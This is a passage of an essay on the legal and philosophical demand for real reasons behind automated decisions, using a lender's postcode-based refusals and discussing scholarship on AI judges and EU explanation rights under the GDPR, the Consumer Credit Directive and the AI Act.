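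One argument for demanding real reasons is that people need them to plan. Suppose a pilot slows down because of thick cloud but tells the pilot behind him that the gap between them had grown too large. The second pilot will not know to slow down the next time they meet cloud, and they may crash, even though the gap would have been a good reason to slow down. Another example is a hypothetical racist judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse, a reason he never uses against white defendants. Each opinion looks acceptable alone, and only a comparison of his cases reveals the problem.

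Babic and Cohen accept that judges often cannot know their real reasons, and that it would be unfair to demand them in those cases. But people can build programs whose reasons are open to inspection, so Babic and Cohen see no excuse for accepting substitutes for the real reasons from a program. They give the same answer to the complaint that critics hold machines to a double standard.

However, their criticism of after-the-fact explanations is too broad. Months after the refusal, someone could rerun the lender's program without the postcode flag and correctly report what decided it. The criticism applies best when a lender presents a formula fitted to its program's decisions as the program's general rule. It is weaker against a checked claim about one applicant, such as that she would have got the loan at a different address.

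Babic and Cohen tentatively support banning opaque programs where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake. They do not want to require simple programs everywhere, because these are sometimes less accurate. One of their simple rules admits a law school applicant if her admission test score divided by 100, plus half her grade average, exceeds 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 175 and an average of 3.8 can work out that she gets 1.75 + 1.9 = 3.65 and is admitted. Such rules become unwieldy with thousands of inputs. But Górski reports that banks often choose simple models for credit scoring because their staff find them easier to work with, so the loss of accuracy may be small there.

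The 2023 and 2026 articles, which share two authors, give compatible practical advice, although they seem to disagree. In the 2023 article, Babic and Cohen wrote that the clerk should admit he does not know why the judge refused parole, and then say that her decision is defensible on several grounds. Both articles object to presenting a justification as an explanation. An honest lender that knew nothing about its program could write, "We do not know what decided your application, but your missed payment would justify a refusal." The lender in the example could find out what decided the application by subtracting 1.2 from the applicant's score, so it has no excuse for not knowing.

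### Whether a program can give a legal reason at all

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects even to AI judges that never make mistakes. He imagines a monster that uses statistical patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, its honest answer would be that certain characters tend to follow others in certain documents. That is not an attempt to show that Tom ought to pay. A judge who mechanically applied a foolish rule would do better, because a rule at least states what people ought to do.

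The monster's opinion would contain legal arguments, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi denies that the monster would base its decision on them. He notes that Volokh deliberately asks an AI judge only for reasons that support its decision, not for an explanation of why it decided that way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this is not enough, especially when the law allows several results. In those cases the losing party has to accept the result partly because of how the court reached it, and he thinks a court that decided by correlation could not defend its procedure as well as one that decided by reasons.

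Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument assumes that AI trained on data can only predict what people would say. The tests on language models make this less clear, because on some problems a model rarely reaches the right answer unless it writes out the steps. He could reply that correlations produced the written steps too. But when critics say that a judge's reasoning is likewise only a process in her brain, he answers that reasoning cannot be reduced to brain processes, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to processes in a computer's circuits. That is a substantial claim about minds, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement that his argument assumes nothing about how brains work.

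He extends the objection to loan decisions, where it is weaker. He accepts that correlations are a proper basis for an economist's forecast, and perhaps for a jury's findings of fact. Whether someone will repay a loan is also a question of fact. A lender must also decide whether it should refuse people at a given level of risk, or use their postcodes at all. Those are questions about what it ought to do, but the people who chose the inputs and the cut-off can answer them themselves.

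Another objection is that a judge's job requires her to decide by the standards she will later have to cite, and to give up a result she cannot justify by them. A text produced in any other way might look like an opinion without being one. But some human opinions would fail this test too, such as one that a clerk writes from the file after the judge has told him only the result.

In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) ask whether it would matter if people discovered that the Chief Justice of the United States was a machine that had made many landmark decisions. Lawyers might well keep citing his opinions as precedents, because the rules in them would be as clear as before. People who had lost by his vote might still ask for a new hearing, like the litigants who had appeared before the corrupt judge Martin Manton. These reactions are consistent, because someone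 with no right to decide a case can still make a good argument.

### What an explanation does for the people involved

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes that reasons serve in law and consider whether explanations of a program's decisions can serve them too. The first is to improve the decision. A judge who has to give reasons may slow down and worry about what her colleagues will think, but a program does neither. The second is to help people challenge a decision. The usual explanation tools provide only clues that an expert must interpret, and a lender has an incentive to be vague with someone who wants its decision changed. The third is to respect people as agents who act for reasons, which they doubt a machine can do.

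Explanations do serve the fourth purpose, strengthening the decision-maker's authority, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider this dangerous. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. A refused applicant might therefore accept a decision she should have challenged. They conclude that a right to an explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

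In their first point, they probably underestimate the effect on people who design and buy these programs, which they mention but expect to be small. A manager who knows she will have to tell applicants about the postcode flag has a strong reason to remove it before anyone applies. Having to write an opinion is supposed to affect a judge in much the same way. But the manager feels that pressure only if the lender has to disclose what decided each application. If any good reason will do, she can keep the flag and cite applicants' missed payments instead.

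### Checking the lender against its own letter

The lender's letter implies that its rule is to refuse people who have missed a payment. A regulator can test this without seeing the program. If last year's records show that the lender approved all 80 applicants who had missed a payment but lived outside the flagged areas, the lender does not follow that rule.

This comparison does not yet prove that the missed payment made no difference to her. Suppose the program had added 0.8 for each mark instead of 0.8 and 1.2. An applicant with either mark alone would score −0.2 and get a loan, while one with both would score 0.6 and be refused. The lender would have approved the same 80 people, but the missed payment, together with her postcode, would have been a real reason for refusing her. To tell the two programs apart, the regulator has to look at applicants who live in the flagged areas and have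 never missed a payment, because the original program refuses them and the other approves them.

The lender can respond in several ways. It can say that the missed payment was only one factor, but then it has to name the others. It can offer a narrower rule, such as refusing people who have missed a payment and have a short credit history, and the regulator can test that rule against the same records. Or it can start refusing everyone who has missed a payment. The letter would then be true of future applicants like her, but the lender would lose about 80 customers a year. It would also need another reason for refusing people in the flagged areas who had always paid on time.

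The applicant cannot run this test alone, because she does not have the other applicants' records. She needs a regulator, a court order or a consumer group that collects refusal letters. A real program may use dozens of inputs, so few applicants are alike in everything except their postcodes. If nearly everyone in the flagged areas has missed a payment, one of the comparison groups will be almost empty. Someone would then have to run invented applications through the program, which requires the lender's cooperation but not its formula.

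### What European law asks for

Three European Union laws give people some right to an explanation.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
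| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Checks of a borrower's creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, including the logic, risks and effects on the decision; a chance to give her own view; and a review | National rules due to apply from November 20, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026, in the Act as adopted in 2024 |

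The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the first of these in February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

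The words "actually applied" require more than a respectable justification. Under this ruling, a lender that cited only the missed payment would not have explained how its program reached the result. It could explain this by telling the applicant that she would have got the loan in another postcode, and that a clean payment record would not have helped. This also meets Górski's objection to technical explanations, because the applicant can understand it without knowing the program's weights.

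The GDPR right has a gap, because a lender may say that an employee made the final decision. The Court had already narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that calculating the score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the check only has to involve automated processing. Its reference to effects on the decision also suggests that lenders must give the real reasons, but courts have had little time to interpret the directive.

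The real reason also matters because that directive requires lenders to base their checks on relevant information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A list of postcodes does not fit that description well, so the applicant may have grounds for complaint that she would never discover from a letter about her missed payment.

The AI Act adds least to loan cases because, as Górski explains, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The article could matter more in hiring, when a manager rejects someone partly because of a program's score. But the "main elements of the decision" could mean either what determined the decision or the grounds the employer chose to state. Article 86's effect also depends on when other rules start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's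 main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but delaying the rules that define those systems would make it unclear which decisions the article covered.

### How far the comparison with judges holds

A judge is responsible for her opinion even if a clerk wrote it. Responsibility for a credit program is harder to trace, because one company may build it and another use it, and Górski notes that neither may know how the other's part works. Babic and colleagues would blame the people behind an unjustified decision. But the lender's managers can answer for the postcode flag only if they know what it does, so holding them responsible is of little use unless they must also test the program.

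Judges are also committed to the reasons they have given, as Frederick Schauer argued. A program scores each new applicant without using the lender's old letters, so the lender has to keep the commitment. It can do so more strictly than most judges could, because a computer can check a stated rule against every past application in minutes. Court cases differ in too many ways for anyone to check a judge's opinions like this.

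Appeal judges review the stated reasons partly because they have little else to go on. An employee who reviewed a loan refusal this way would uphold it, because the applicant did miss a payment and that is a respectable reason to refuse. The rule in *Chenery* would not help the applicant either, because the lender gave that reason from the start. The reviewer should first rerun the application without the flag, then consider the applicant's finances again. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that everyone who lost before an AI judge would appeal, and that having a human judge decide the cases again would make the program redundant. This problem is serious for courts, where almost every case has a loser, but less serious for loans, because people who get one have no reason to appeal.

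Programs also make many more decisions than judges do. If a judge dislikes surly men, only those who come before her suffer for it. If 200,000 people apply to the lender in a year and 5 percent of them live in flagged areas, it refuses 10,000 people because of their postcodes, and other lenders may use the same program. This scale is a good reason to demand more of a program than of a judge. It also makes the demand easier to meet, because one investigation can cover all 10,000 refusals, and 200,000 decisions under one unchanging rule are better evidence than the rulings in the Israeli parole study.

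The biggest difference between a judge and an algorithm is that people can examine how the algorithm reaches its decisions. The lender can work out what decided an application from its formula or, if the program is too large to read, rerun it with different inputs. It has to choose those inputs carefully, because changing only the postcode may produce a combination of facts unlike any in the training data, and the program may respond oddly.

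Companies often keep their programs secret to protect their business. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. By Górski's account, it did so because the judge had a separate rationale for the decision. But a separate rationale can hide the program's influence, just as the missed payment hid the postcode's influence. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An official could then discover the postcode flag without revealing the formula to the lender's competitors.
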